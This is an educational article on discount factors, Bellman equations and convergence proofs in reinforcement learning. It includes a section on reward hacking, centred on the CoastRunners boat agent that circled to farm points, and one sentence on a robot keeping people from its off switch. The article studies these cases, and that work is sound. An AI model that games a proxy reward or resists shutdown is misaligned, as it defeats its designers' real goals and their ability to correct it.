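# Discounted return as the objective of learning agents, and what follows when the reward is wrong

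## Background: rewards, returns and discounting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical reward it receives after each action. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Most methods give later rewards less weight. The designers choose a number from 0 to 1, the discount factor γ, and multiply each reward by γ once for every step of delay. The sum of these weighted rewards is the discounted return. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) describes it as the most popular optimality criterion in the field, but problematic when the task itself gives no reason to discount.

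### A vacuum cleaner with three states

Researchers usually state the agent's problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

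Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has a battery that can be full, half full or empty, and each step is one day. With a full battery, the robot has two actions, quiet mode and turbo mode. In quiet mode it cleans one room, and the battery is full again by morning. In turbo mode it cleans two rooms but drains the battery, which then needs two days on the dock, the first to reach half and the second to reach full. The reward is the number of rooms cleaned that day. Every transition is certain, which keeps the arithmetic easy. In a more realistic version, turbo mode might drain the battery only on some days, and the model would include a probability for that.

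A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. Only the full battery offers a choice, so the two simplest policies are "always quiet", with rewards 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on, and "always turbo", with rewards 2, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 and so on. The discounted return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is today's reward, r₁ tomorrow's, and so on. Starting from a full battery at γ = 0.9, always quiet comes to 10 and always turbo to about 7.4.

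The value of a state under a policy is the expected return (the average over chance outcomes) from starting in that state and following the policy. Under always quiet, again at γ = 0.9, a full battery has value 10, a half-full one 9 and an empty one 8.1, because the robot must first go one or two days without reward, respectively, in the last two cases. An action value is the expected return from taking a given action now and following the policy from then on. If the robot uses turbo once on a full battery and is quiet from then on, it gets 2 today and starts tomorrow with an empty battery, so the value of that action is 2 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 9.29, compared with 10 for staying quiet.

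Value-based planning means computing or estimating these values and taking the action with the highest one. The sum above, today's reward plus γ times the value of tomorrow's state, is an instance of the Bellman equation, the recursion these methods are based on. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. For the vacuum cleaner at γ = 0.9, the optimal policy is "always quiet".

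The vacuum cleaner's job has no end point, which makes it a continuing task. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, give other examples, such as routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's inventory and controlling the temperature of a data center. In an episodic task, such as a board game or a run through a maze, the interaction stops when the agent reaches a terminal state, and a new episode then starts afresh. Language model training is usually episodic too. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, treat each complete response as one episode. An episode contains finitely many rewards, so their undiscounted sum is finite and γ can be 1.

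### The weight of the future

Small differences in γ have large effects at long delays.

| γ | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 10 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 100 steps |

A reward 100 steps away has to be 2.7 times as large as an immediate one to contribute equally to the return when γ = 0.99, and about 38,000 times as large when γ = 0.9.

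The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), roughly measures how far ahead the agent's objective reaches, though later rewards still count. The steps within it carry a little under two thirds of the total weight, and three times as many steps carry about 95%. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps after which all later rewards can add at most a small chosen amount to the return multiplied by 1−γ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, this horizon is 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

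Horizons are measured in steps, and a step can be any length of time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that for an agent acting ten times a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds. Murphy also shows that discounting favors speed. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. At γ = 0, the agent is completely myopic and counts only the immediate reward.

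### Why discount?

The most common reason to discount is to keep returns finite. Without discounting, always quiet and always turbo both earn an infinite total over an endless run of days, so we cannot rank them by total reward. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, every return is finite. A steady reward of 1 per step, for example, adds up to 1/(1−γ). Without discounting, we can instead compare policies by their long-run average reward per step, which is 1 for always quiet and 2/3 for always turbo.

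Discounting can also represent a risk that all rewards stop. If the robot has a 1% chance of breaking down for good each night, whatever it did that day, the probability that it survives to collect a reward 100 days away is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The expected undiscounted total for this fragile robot equals the discounted return, at γ = 0.99, of a robot that never breaks. The fragile robot's expected lifetime is 100 days, which equals the effective horizon. *Why wait?* (2026) connects this reading to life-history theory in biology, where 1−γ corresponds to a hazard of death. Dewanto and Gallagher list engine failure and a person shutting down a robot among the events this risk could cover, but they note that the equality requires a constant risk that does not depend on the agent's states or actions. That condition fails if the robot wears itself out in turbo mode or can keep people away from its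 off switch.

Discounting can also represent impatience. People often want things sooner, and money now can earn interest. As an interest rate, γ = 0.99 is about 1% per step and γ = 0.9 is about 11%. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), economists treat the discount factor as a basic fact about someone's preferences, following Tjalling Koopmans, who derived it in 1960 from assumptions about how people rank streams of consumption. Changing the discount factor can abruptly change the best plan. *Why wait?* considers a stock that multiplies by a factor A each step, with a reward equal to whatever the agent consumes. The best plan is to consume everything at once if γA is below 1, and never to consume if it is above 1. With growth of 5% per step, an agent with γ = 0.9 therefore consumes the whole stock on the first step, while one with γ = 0.99 saves forever.

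The last reason is that a lower γ steadies the value estimates of an agent that doesn't know its MDP and has to learn from experience. A return that reaches far ahead adds up many random rewards, so it varies more from one trial to the next. Value-based methods also commonly update the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next, so errors pass backwards, multiplied by γ at each step. An error of the same size and sign at every step can therefore build up to 10 times its size at γ = 0.9 and 100 times at γ = 0.99. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives this propagation as the cause of the instability and overestimation that researchers see in neural-network agents when γ is close to 1. It also notes that lowering γ has a drawback, because the agent then optimises a different objective.

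*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports the trade-off in an experiment on one benchmark. An agent adjusted the settings of a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, while the algorithm ran. Larger discount factors made planning over a long run easier but learning less stable, and with the best-performing version of the reward, the default of 0.99 gave the most effective learning. The general pattern is familiar enough that, according to *AdaGamma* (2026), a growing body of work treats discounting as regularisation, a deliberate simplification that keeps a learner from fitting noise.

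### Goal or setting

These reasons give γ two different roles. Impatience and a real, constant risk of ending make γ part of the goal, because it then describes what someone wants or what the world is like, and a different γ would be wrong. When γ is used to keep sums finite or make learning steadier, it is a setting of the algorithm. Dewanto and Gallagher call this second kind of discounting "artificial", because γ belongs to the solution method while the designers care about something else, such as the total reward of an episode or the reward per step.

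The agent's computations are the same whether γ reflects the owner's preferences or was chosen to make training easier. With γ = 0.5, the vacuum cleaner's discounted return from a full battery is 2.00 if it always runs on quiet and 2.29 if it always runs on turbo. Turbo is therefore optimal, and the robot cleans two rooms every three days when it could have cleaned three. This is correct behaviour for an owner who has guests arriving tonight and cares far more about today than about the rest of the week. But if an engineer chose 0.5 because training ran more smoothly, it is a mistake, even though the robot's plan is optimal for that γ.

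Naik and colleagues make the same point with an agent that can take a reward of 1 immediately or a reward of 2 after five steps. Waiting gives the higher discounted return only if γ is high enough. They write that, for algorithms that act greedily on discounted values, the discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved".

In practice, γ is sometimes part of the objective and sometimes only an aid to learning. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (2021) observes that most applications are concerned with the undiscounted total reward, although the agent estimates its values with a γ below 1, commonly 0.99 in simulated robot control. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) holds that γ should ideally come from the task, but acknowledges that lowering it stabilizes neural-network agents even when the objective is undiscounted. A claim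 that a policy is "optimal" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies γ and whether that γ is part of the intended objective.

### Where a policy spends its time

The return mixes two things together: where the agent goes, and how much reward it gets there. The occupancy measure separates them. It is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state, or in each pair of a state s and an action a. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it as

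μ(s, a) = (1−γ) × the expected sum of γᵗ over all steps t at which the agent is in s and takes a

The factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to 1. For always turbo at γ = 0.9, starting from a full battery, the shares are 0.37 for the full battery, 0.33 for the empty one and 0.30 for the half-full one. Each state takes up a third of the actual time, but discounting gives larger shares to the states that come first.

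If R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, the expected return is a weighted sum of rewards:

expected return = 1/(1−γ) × the sum of μ(s, a) × R(s, a) over all pairs

If the agent always uses turbo, only the full battery brings reward, so the sum is 0.37 × 2 = 0.74, and multiplying by 10 gives the 7.4 found earlier. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use the same identity without the factor 1−γ and call the weights discounted visit counts.

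The weights depend on the policy, the environment and γ, not on the reward. So if the reward is wrong for some state and action, the error distorts a policy's return in proportion to the time the agent spends there under that policy. A large error in a state the agent rarely visits has little effect on the return, but an agent that learns to maximise the faulty reward may move to that state and stay there.

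### True reward, specified reward and reward hacking

The true reward expresses what the designers want. The specified reward, often called the "proxy", is the one the agent receives. Designers may write it by hand or train a model on human judgements to produce it. The two rewards seldom match. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to cover arrival time, comfort, traffic law and more. Many of these factors are hard to measure reliably, and the designers would have to weigh them carefully against one another.

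Reward hacking is scoring highly on the specified reward through behaviour that the designers would not want. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, repeatedly knocking over three targets and timing each lap to meet them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

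DeepMind (2020) later wrote that the points for targets had changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. OpenAI's agent scored more than anyone can by completing the course in the normal way, so normal racing is not optimal for that score. But OpenAI described the behaviour of one trained agent and did not work out the best possible policy, so circling may not be optimal either.

Reward hacking has proved awkward to define formally. Skalse and colleagues, who offered the first definition, call two reward functions hackable if there is a pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders. Laidlaw and colleagues want a definition that also excludes unreasonable proxies, such as the exact negative of the true reward. They therefore start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require the specified reward to correlate with the true one over the states and actions in that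 policy's occupancy measure. Hacking has occurred if optimising the specified reward then leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, the specified reward is average speed and the true reward is the negative of total commuting time. The two are correlated under normal driving, but the correlation breaks down when average speed is optimised.

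The vacuum cleaner with γ = 0.5 fails only because of its discount factor. Its specified reward, rooms cleaned, is exactly what its owner wants, so it is not a case of reward hacking under any of these definitions.

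## Proofs that planning with value functions finds an optimal policy

The vacuum cleaner has a choice in only one state, so comparing two sums was enough to find its best policy. With more states, comparing every policy soon becomes impractical. An agent with two actions in each of 30 states has more than a billion policies, even counting only those that always take the same action in the same state. Value-based planning avoids this comparison by solving one set of equations for the best achievable values and then deriving the policy from the solution. The proofs that this works date from the 1950s and 1960s and are short enough to give almost in full.

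### The Bellman optimality equation

Write V*(s) for the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. These optimal values satisfy

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V*(s′) ]

where the sum Σ runs over all possible next states s′. The term r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a now. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, so the sum is the average value of the state where the agent ends up, assuming that it acts as well as possible from there. The factor γ accounts for the one step of delay, and the maximum picks the action with the best total. The ordinary Bellman equation, which gives the value of one fixed policy, has the same form without the maximum.

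There is one such equation for each state. For the vacuum cleaner at γ = 0.9 they are:

- V*(full) = the larger of 1 + 0.9 × V*(full) and 2 + 0.9 × V*(empty)
- V*(half) = 0.9 × V*(full)
- V*(empty) = 0.9 × V*(half)

The values 10, 9 and 8.1 solve all three equations, but we don't yet know that this is the only solution. We also don't yet know that a single policy achieves the best value from every state, because the definition of V* allows a different policy for each starting state.

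### Why errors shrink by a factor γ

The Bellman optimality operator B turns any table V of guesses, one number per state, into a new table BV by putting V into the right-hand side of the equation. A solution of the equation is a table that B leaves unchanged.

Let V and W be two tables, and let d be the largest difference between them in any state. After we apply B to both, the largest difference is at most γd. The proof has three steps.

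1. Pick a state and an action, and compute the action's total (the expression in square brackets) from each table. The immediate reward is the same in both totals and cancels. What remains is γ times an average of the differences between V and W in the next states. Each of those is at most d, so their average is too, and the two totals differ by at most γd.
2. B keeps only the highest total in each state. Suppose action a has the highest total under V. Its total under W is at most γd lower, and the highest total under W is at least as high as that. So W's maximum is at most γd below V's. The same argument with the tables swapped shows that V's maximum is at most γd below W's.
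3. This holds in every state, so it holds in the state where BV and BW differ most.

Mathematicians call such an operator a contraction. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, write out the argument for a fixed policy, which involves no maximum, and cite the general case. Both cases require γ to be below 1. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that without discounting, the operator is no longer a contraction, so applying it repeatedly is no longer guaranteed to converge. If we set γ = 1 for the vacuum cleaner and start from zero, the estimate for a full battery goes 2, 3, 4, 5 and never converges.

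### One solution, and one policy that is best everywhere

The equation has only one solution. If V and W both solve it and are a distance d apart, applying B leaves both unchanged, so the distance is still d. But applying B also reduces the distance to at most γd. Since γ < 1, d must be zero, so V and W are the same.

The contraction also gives a way to find the solution, called value iteration. It starts with any table and applies B repeatedly. Each application, or sweep, changes the table by at most γ times as much as the previous sweep did, so the changes shrink geometrically and the table converges to one that B leaves unchanged. For the vacuum cleaner at γ = 0.9, starting from zero, the sweeps are as follows.

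| Sweeps | Full | Half full | Empty | Largest error | Best-looking action on a full battery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | turbo |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | quiet |
| 2 | 2.80 | 1.80 | 0 | 8.10 | quiet |
| 3 | 3.52 | 2.52 | 1.62 | 6.48 | quiet |
| 4 | 4.17 | 3.17 | 2.27 | 5.83 | quiet |
| Limit | 10 | 9 | 8.10 | 0 | quiet |

The last column shows the greedy action, which has the highest total according to the current table. This action is already correct after one sweep, when the values are still off by as much as 9. An agent only needs its estimates to rank the actions correctly, and that can happen long before the estimates are accurate.

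It remains to show that the solution, V, is the value function of some policy and that no policy does better. Let π be a policy that takes a greedy action with respect to V in each state, breaking ties arbitrarily. Then V satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for π. The value function of π satisfies it too, and the equation has only one solution by step 1 of the contraction proof, so the two are equal.

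Let U be the value function of any other policy. Applying B to U can't lower it in any state, because B uses the best first action and the policy's own first action is among the options. B also preserves order, meaning that if one table is at least as high as another in every state, it still is after a sweep. So further sweeps can't lower it either, and they converge to V. The other policy therefore earns no more than V in any state.

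The policy π is deterministic, since it takes one fixed action in each state. Belomestny and colleagues add that an agent gains nothing by basing its actions on its whole history. *CertRL* (2020) gives versions of the convergence proofs for planning in Coq, a proof assistant that checks each step by computer.

It isn't obvious that one policy can be best from every starting state. Naik and colleagues stress that the usual definition of optimality only partly orders policies. If one policy is better from some states and worse from others, neither ranks above the other. This isn't a problem with a table, which can combine the good choices of both policies, but an agent whose neural network can't represent every policy may not be able to combine them.

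We can also find an optimal policy using the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time spent in each state-action pair. Expected return is linear in these shares, and so are the constraints that determine which shares a policy can achieve. Finding the best shares is therefore a linear program, which Belomestny and colleagues note can be solved in polynomial time. To recover the policy, we divide the share of each state-action pair by the total share of its state.

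### The cost of patience

After k sweeps of value iteration, the largest error is at most γᵏ times its initial value. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this bound to show that the number of sweeps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). Cutting the error a hundredfold takes about 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, about 459 at γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 at γ = 0.999. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* likewise notes that models of saving and consumption take longer to solve when the agents are more patient.

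The starting error also tends to be larger when γ is high. With rewards between 0 and 1, values can reach 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. A planner that starts from zero may therefore take 44 sweeps to get every value correct to within 0.1 at γ = 0.9, but 688 at γ = 0.99.

Researchers have tried to speed up the process with momentum, an optimisation technique that carries part of each change over into the next. According to Belomestny and colleagues, some papers prove that this method converges when evaluating one fixed policy, under restrictive assumptions about how the agent moves between states. These papers do not prove it for the versions that include the maximum.

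### Policy improvement

Policy iteration starts with a complete policy, whereas value iteration produces one only at the end. The planner computes the current policy's value function exactly, switches to the greedy action in every state, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

At γ = 0.9, the vacuum cleaner's initial policy of always using turbo is worth 7.38 from a full battery. Using quiet mode once and then returning to turbo is worth 1 + 0.9 × 7.38 = 7.64. This is higher, so the planner switches to always using quiet mode, which is worth 10. Using turbo once and then returning to quiet mode is worth only 9.29, as calculated earlier, so the planner stops.

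In this example, comparing actions one step ahead led to a policy that was better in the long run. The policy improvement theorem guarantees that this method never makes the policy worse. Suppose that, from every state, taking one step with the new policy and then returning to the old one is at least as good as following the old policy throughout. Then two steps of the new policy are at least as good as one, because wherever the first step leads, taking a second new step is no worse than returning to the old policy. The same reasoning extends to any number of steps. Rewards after the first n steps have a weight of at most γⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so following the new policy for ever is also at least as good as following the old one.

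If switching actions can't improve the value of any state, the policy's values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, so the policy is optimal. Each earlier round raises the value of at least one state and lowers none, so no policy repeats. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, the planner must eventually stop.

The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* equates policy iteration with Newton's method, which solves a curved equation by repeatedly replacing it with a straight-line approximation. In policy iteration, fixing the policy removes the maximum and leaves linear equations. Solving them exactly makes each round take more computation than a sweep of value iteration, which can be a serious drawback for a large problem. Belomestny and colleagues give a worst-case guarantee for policy iteration that improves by the same factor γ per round.

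### Q-learning

Both kinds of iteration require a known model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes: the planner must have the transition probabilities and rewards before it starts. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, does without them. The agent keeps a table Q(s, a) of estimated action values and corrects one entry after each step it takes:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max over b of Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

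Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and b ranges over the actions available there. The bracket is a new estimate, based on what just happened, minus the old one. The step size α sets how much of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's estimate for turbo mode on a full battery is 5. It uses turbo, cleans two rooms and ends up with an empty battery, a state it currently values at 4. The new estimate is 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, and with α = 0.1 the old estimate rises to 5.06.

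Each correction is a noisy, partial version of a value iteration sweep. The agent uses one sampled next state instead of averaging over all possible ones, and it updates one state-action pair instead of the whole table. The estimates still converge to the optimal action values with probability 1 under two main conditions.

The agent must keep trying every action in every state. Suppose the vacuum cleaner starts with all estimates at zero, happens to use turbo first, and from then on always takes the action with the highest estimate. Turbo's estimate becomes positive while quiet mode's stays at zero, so the robot never tries quiet mode. Its estimate for turbo settles at 7.38, the correct value of always using turbo, but it never finds the policy worth 10.

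The step sizes must also shrink at a suitable rate. Their sum has to be infinite, so that the estimates can recover from any starting point. The sum of their squares has to be finite, so that random noise eventually averages out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both requirements. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the second, so the estimates keep fluctuating if rewards or transitions are random.

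*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) traces the first proof to an outline in Watkins's 1989 work and a fuller version by Watkins and Dayan in 1992. Later authors generalised the proof and worked out convergence rates. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) produced the first computer-checked proof, using the proof assistant Lean. One reason to check these proofs by computer is that convergence proofs in this field are easy to get wrong. Zhang cites a peer-reviewed 2012 paper on a different algorithm; the paper's erratum shows that one of its major results was false.

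Zhang's theorem covers an agent that explores with one fixed policy. Under that policy, the agent can reach any state-action pair from any other and doesn't cycle through them periodically. The step size at time t is 1/(t+2) raised to a power between 2/3 and 1. The lower limit of 2/3 comes from the proof technique. When the samples are independent, Zhang's proof allows all step sizes that meet the two sum conditions.

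The theorem applies only in the limit and does not bound the number of steps needed to reach a good policy. In experiments with Q-learning, Dewanto and Gallagher found a trade-off like the one in planning. Higher discount factors slowed convergence, and lower ones led to policies with worse long-run average reward.

### Acting on estimates that are wrong

Any real planner stops before its values are exact. Suppose that its estimate of V* is wrong by at most ε in every state and that it always takes the greedy action. Belomestny and colleagues give the classic bound on the damage: from every state, the agent's return falls short of the optimum by at most

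2γε / (1−γ)

When the agent compares two actions, the error in its estimate changes each action's total by at most γε, so it may prefer an action that is worse than the best one by up to 2γε. It may lose this much at every step, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most 2γε/(1−γ). If the agent estimates action values instead of state values, the bound is slightly larger, 2ε/(1−γ), because the error is not multiplied by γ before the comparison.

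The bound can become useless near γ = 1. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent knows every value to within 1% of the highest possible one. At γ = 0.9 this means ε = 0.1, and the loss is at most 1.8 out of a possible 10. At γ = 0.99 the same relative accuracy means ε = 1 and a bound of 198, which guarantees nothing because no policy can earn more than 100.

The actual loss is often much smaller than the bound. For the vacuum cleaner at γ = 0.9, quiet mode beats a single use of turbo by 0.71. The robot makes the wrong choice only if its estimates are off by at least about 0.39, in opposite directions for the full and the empty battery. Smaller errors cause no loss. When the errors are just above 0.39, the bound is 7.1, but the robot loses only 2.62 because it faces the choice just once every three days after it starts using turbo.

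Still, the robot needs more precise estimates when γ is higher. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.49, barely higher in absolute terms, but a full battery is worth 100 instead of 10. The tolerable error therefore falls from about 4% of the value to about 0.5%. Most of a far-sighted agent's value function is reward that it will collect whatever it does today, so even a small percentage error can be larger than the part that depends on today's action.

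An agent can also rely less on the estimates by searching ahead before it acts. In tree search with a learned value function, the agent uses a model to list the possible sequences of actions and outcomes over the next n steps and applies the learned estimates only to the final states. It then works backwards, averaging over chance outcomes and taking the maximum over its own actions. If the tree is complete and the model is correct, this applies the Bellman operator n times. An error of ε at the end of the tree shrinks to at most γⁿε at the present state, and if the agent repeats the search at every step, the bound on its loss becomes 2γⁿε/(1−γ).

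Ten steps of search therefore reduce the bound to 39% of its one-step size at γ = 0.9, but only to 91% at γ = 0.99. The search tree also grows exponentially with depth. Even with two actions and no randomness, there are 1,024 sequences of ten steps. Practical programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, follow only promising lines, so the guarantee for complete trees doesn't directly apply to them. In those games a win also counts the same however late it comes, so γ equals 1 and the shrinking factor disappears. Search has other advantages there, such as reaching finished games, whose value the program knows exactly.

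### The two-choice problem

Naik and colleagues' problem, a choice between a reward of 1 now and 2 later, is small enough to solve completely. In state 0, the agent goes left for the 1 or right for the 2. Both paths lead back to state 0, where it chooses again, and there are no other choices or rewards. *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2020) uses the same problem and gives average rewards of 0.2 per step for left and 0.4 for right, so each loop takes five steps.

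The reward of 2 arrives on the fifth step, after four steps of delay, and has weight γ⁴. After five steps the agent is back where it started, with everything that follows multiplied by γ⁵. If it always makes the same choice, the value V of state 0 therefore satisfies

- always left: V = 1 + γ⁵V, so V = 1/(1−γ⁵)
- always right: V = 2γ⁴ + γ⁵V, so V = 2γ⁴/(1−γ⁵)

| γ | Always left | Always right | Optimal choice |
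| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.22 | left |
| 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 | right |

The denominators are the same, so right is better than left only when 2γ⁴ is greater than 1, which means γ must be above (1/2)^(1/4), or about 0.841. *Demystifying Discounting* (Naik, 2024) agrees, giving left as the best policy at γ = 0 and right at γ = 0.9.

Policy improvement gives the same answer. At γ = 0.9, an agent that always goes left has a value of 2.44, and going right once would give it 1.31 + 0.59 × 2.44 = 2.75, so it switches to going right. At γ = 0.8, an agent that always goes right has a value of 1.22 and could get 1.40 by going left once, so it switches to going left. Value iteration takes a little longer because each sweep carries the effect of the reward back only one state. At γ = 0.9, with all values starting at zero, the greedy choice is still left after three sweeps and becomes right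 after four.

Going right earns twice as much in the long run, whatever the discount factor. At γ = 0.8, every theorem in this section holds and the planner converges quickly to the unique solution, but the policy it finds earns only half the achievable reward per step.

Raising the discount factor γ can change the optimal choice more than once. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where going left gives an immediate reward of 10 and going right gives 0, then 50, then −50. Going right is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the agent goes left because it gives too little weight to the 50. Above it, the agent goes left because it also gives substantial weight to the −50 that follows.

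### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume a finite table with a separate entry for every state or state-action pair. Changing one entry then doesn't change the others, and the planner can choose the best action in each state independently. Large systems use neural networks, in which one adjustment affects the estimates for many states, so the proofs don't establish whether such a system will behave like an optimal planner.

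The agent must also observe the state. If the vacuum cleaner's gauge also showed "full" when the battery was half full, the same action after the same reading would have different consequences depending on what the vacuum cleaner did the day before. The readings would not form an MDP, and a good policy might need memory. Belomestny and colleagues treat such problems as a separate class, partially observable MDPs, and leave them out of most of their survey.

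The proofs don't depend on where the reward comes from. The contraction argument works because r(s, a) is the same in both totals and cancels, whether or not it is correct. If r were the CoastRunners score, value iteration would converge at the same rate to the best policy for collecting points.

Exploration matters only to an agent that has to learn. A planner with a correct model can work out that an action is disastrous without taking it, but Q-learning's guarantee requires the agent to keep taking every action in every state, including the disastrous ones.

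## Axioms: which goals can be written as a discounted sum of rewards

The proofs in the previous section take the reward function as given, but a designer has to find one that expresses a goal, and for some goals there isn't one. In 2004, however, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) formalised this claim in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* and worked out which goals it holds for.

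### Goals as rankings

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Because most environments involve chance, the designer must also rank lotteries, which assign probabilities to histories. Each policy produces a lottery for every history length, and the designer prefers one policy to another if she prefers its lottery at every length beyond some point. The hypothesis holds for her goal if some reward function and discount rank all policies as she does.

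It is much easier to find a reward that only has to make the intended policy the best one. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that if the goal is to follow a particular deterministic policy, it is enough to give a reward of 1 for each action that agrees with it and −1 for any other. But training often ends before the agent reaches the best policy, and then the reward also has to rank the suboptimal policies correctly. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason to study whole rankings of policies.

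### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions for rational preferences among lotteries.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted.
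- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there are odds at which a lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when we can give every history a number, its utility, so that the preferred of two lotteries is always the one with the higher expected utility. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged.

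This is already enough to define a reward. If each step's reward is the change it makes to the utility of the history so far, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. However, such a reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start. Value-based planning needs a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, and guaranteeing one requires a fifth axiom.

### Temporal γ-indifference

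Suppose the designer prefers future A to future B, and we put the same step t in front of both. Bowling and colleagues require that adding this step multiply the strength of her preference by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which may depend on t but not on A or B.

"Strength of preference" seems to presuppose numbers, but lotteries can express it. If γ(t) = 0.5, the designer must be indifferent between these two:

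- a 2/3 chance of t followed by A, and a 1/3 chance of B without t
- a 2/3 chance of t followed by B, and a 1/3 chance of A without t

In the first lottery, the better future is twice as likely to be the one that comes after t. Since t halves the difference between the futures, the two effects cancel. In general, the probabilities are 1/(1+γ(t)) and γ(t)/(1+γ(t)). At γ(t) = 1 they are equal, so the designer doesn't mind which of the two futures comes after t.

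The Markov reward theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each step such that expected utility ranks the lotteries correctly and

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every history h, where the empty history has utility 0. This is the same recursion as in the Bellman equation, except that the discount can change from one step to the next. Researchers call this transition-dependent discounting. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean, and they give an efficient algorithm that constructs the reward and the discount from the preferences.

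The usual discounted return is the special case in which γ(t) is a constant below 1. If γ(t) is always 1, the objective is total or average reward, and if it is 0 at certain steps, episodes end at those steps. The preferences determine which case applies, so the discount here is part of the goal rather than a setting of the algorithm.

### Three paths along a cliff

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) shows that a constant discount restricts which goals can be expressed, using the example of an agent that walks along the side of a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0, and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up.

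Pitis also assigns values to some mixed routes. From the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80, and walking one step first is worth 70. From the high path, jumping down twice in a row is worth 70, and walking one step first is worth 60. Delay lowers the value by 10 in both cases.

Suppose we try to represent these values with three states, one per path, and a constant γ. Let x be the reward for a step along the high path. Walking one step and then jumping down twice is worth x + 70γ, which has to equal 60, so x = 60 − 70γ. Staying on the high path forever is then worth x/(1−γ), and the same calculation works for the middle path:

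- high path forever: 70 − 10/(1−γ)
- middle path forever: 80 − 10/(1−γ)

The middle path's value is 10 higher than the high path's for every γ, but it should be 50 lower. At γ = 0.9, the middle path has a value of −20 instead of 0, and the high path has a value of −30 instead of 50. The high path's value is correct only at γ = 0.5, and the middle path's only at γ = 0.875.

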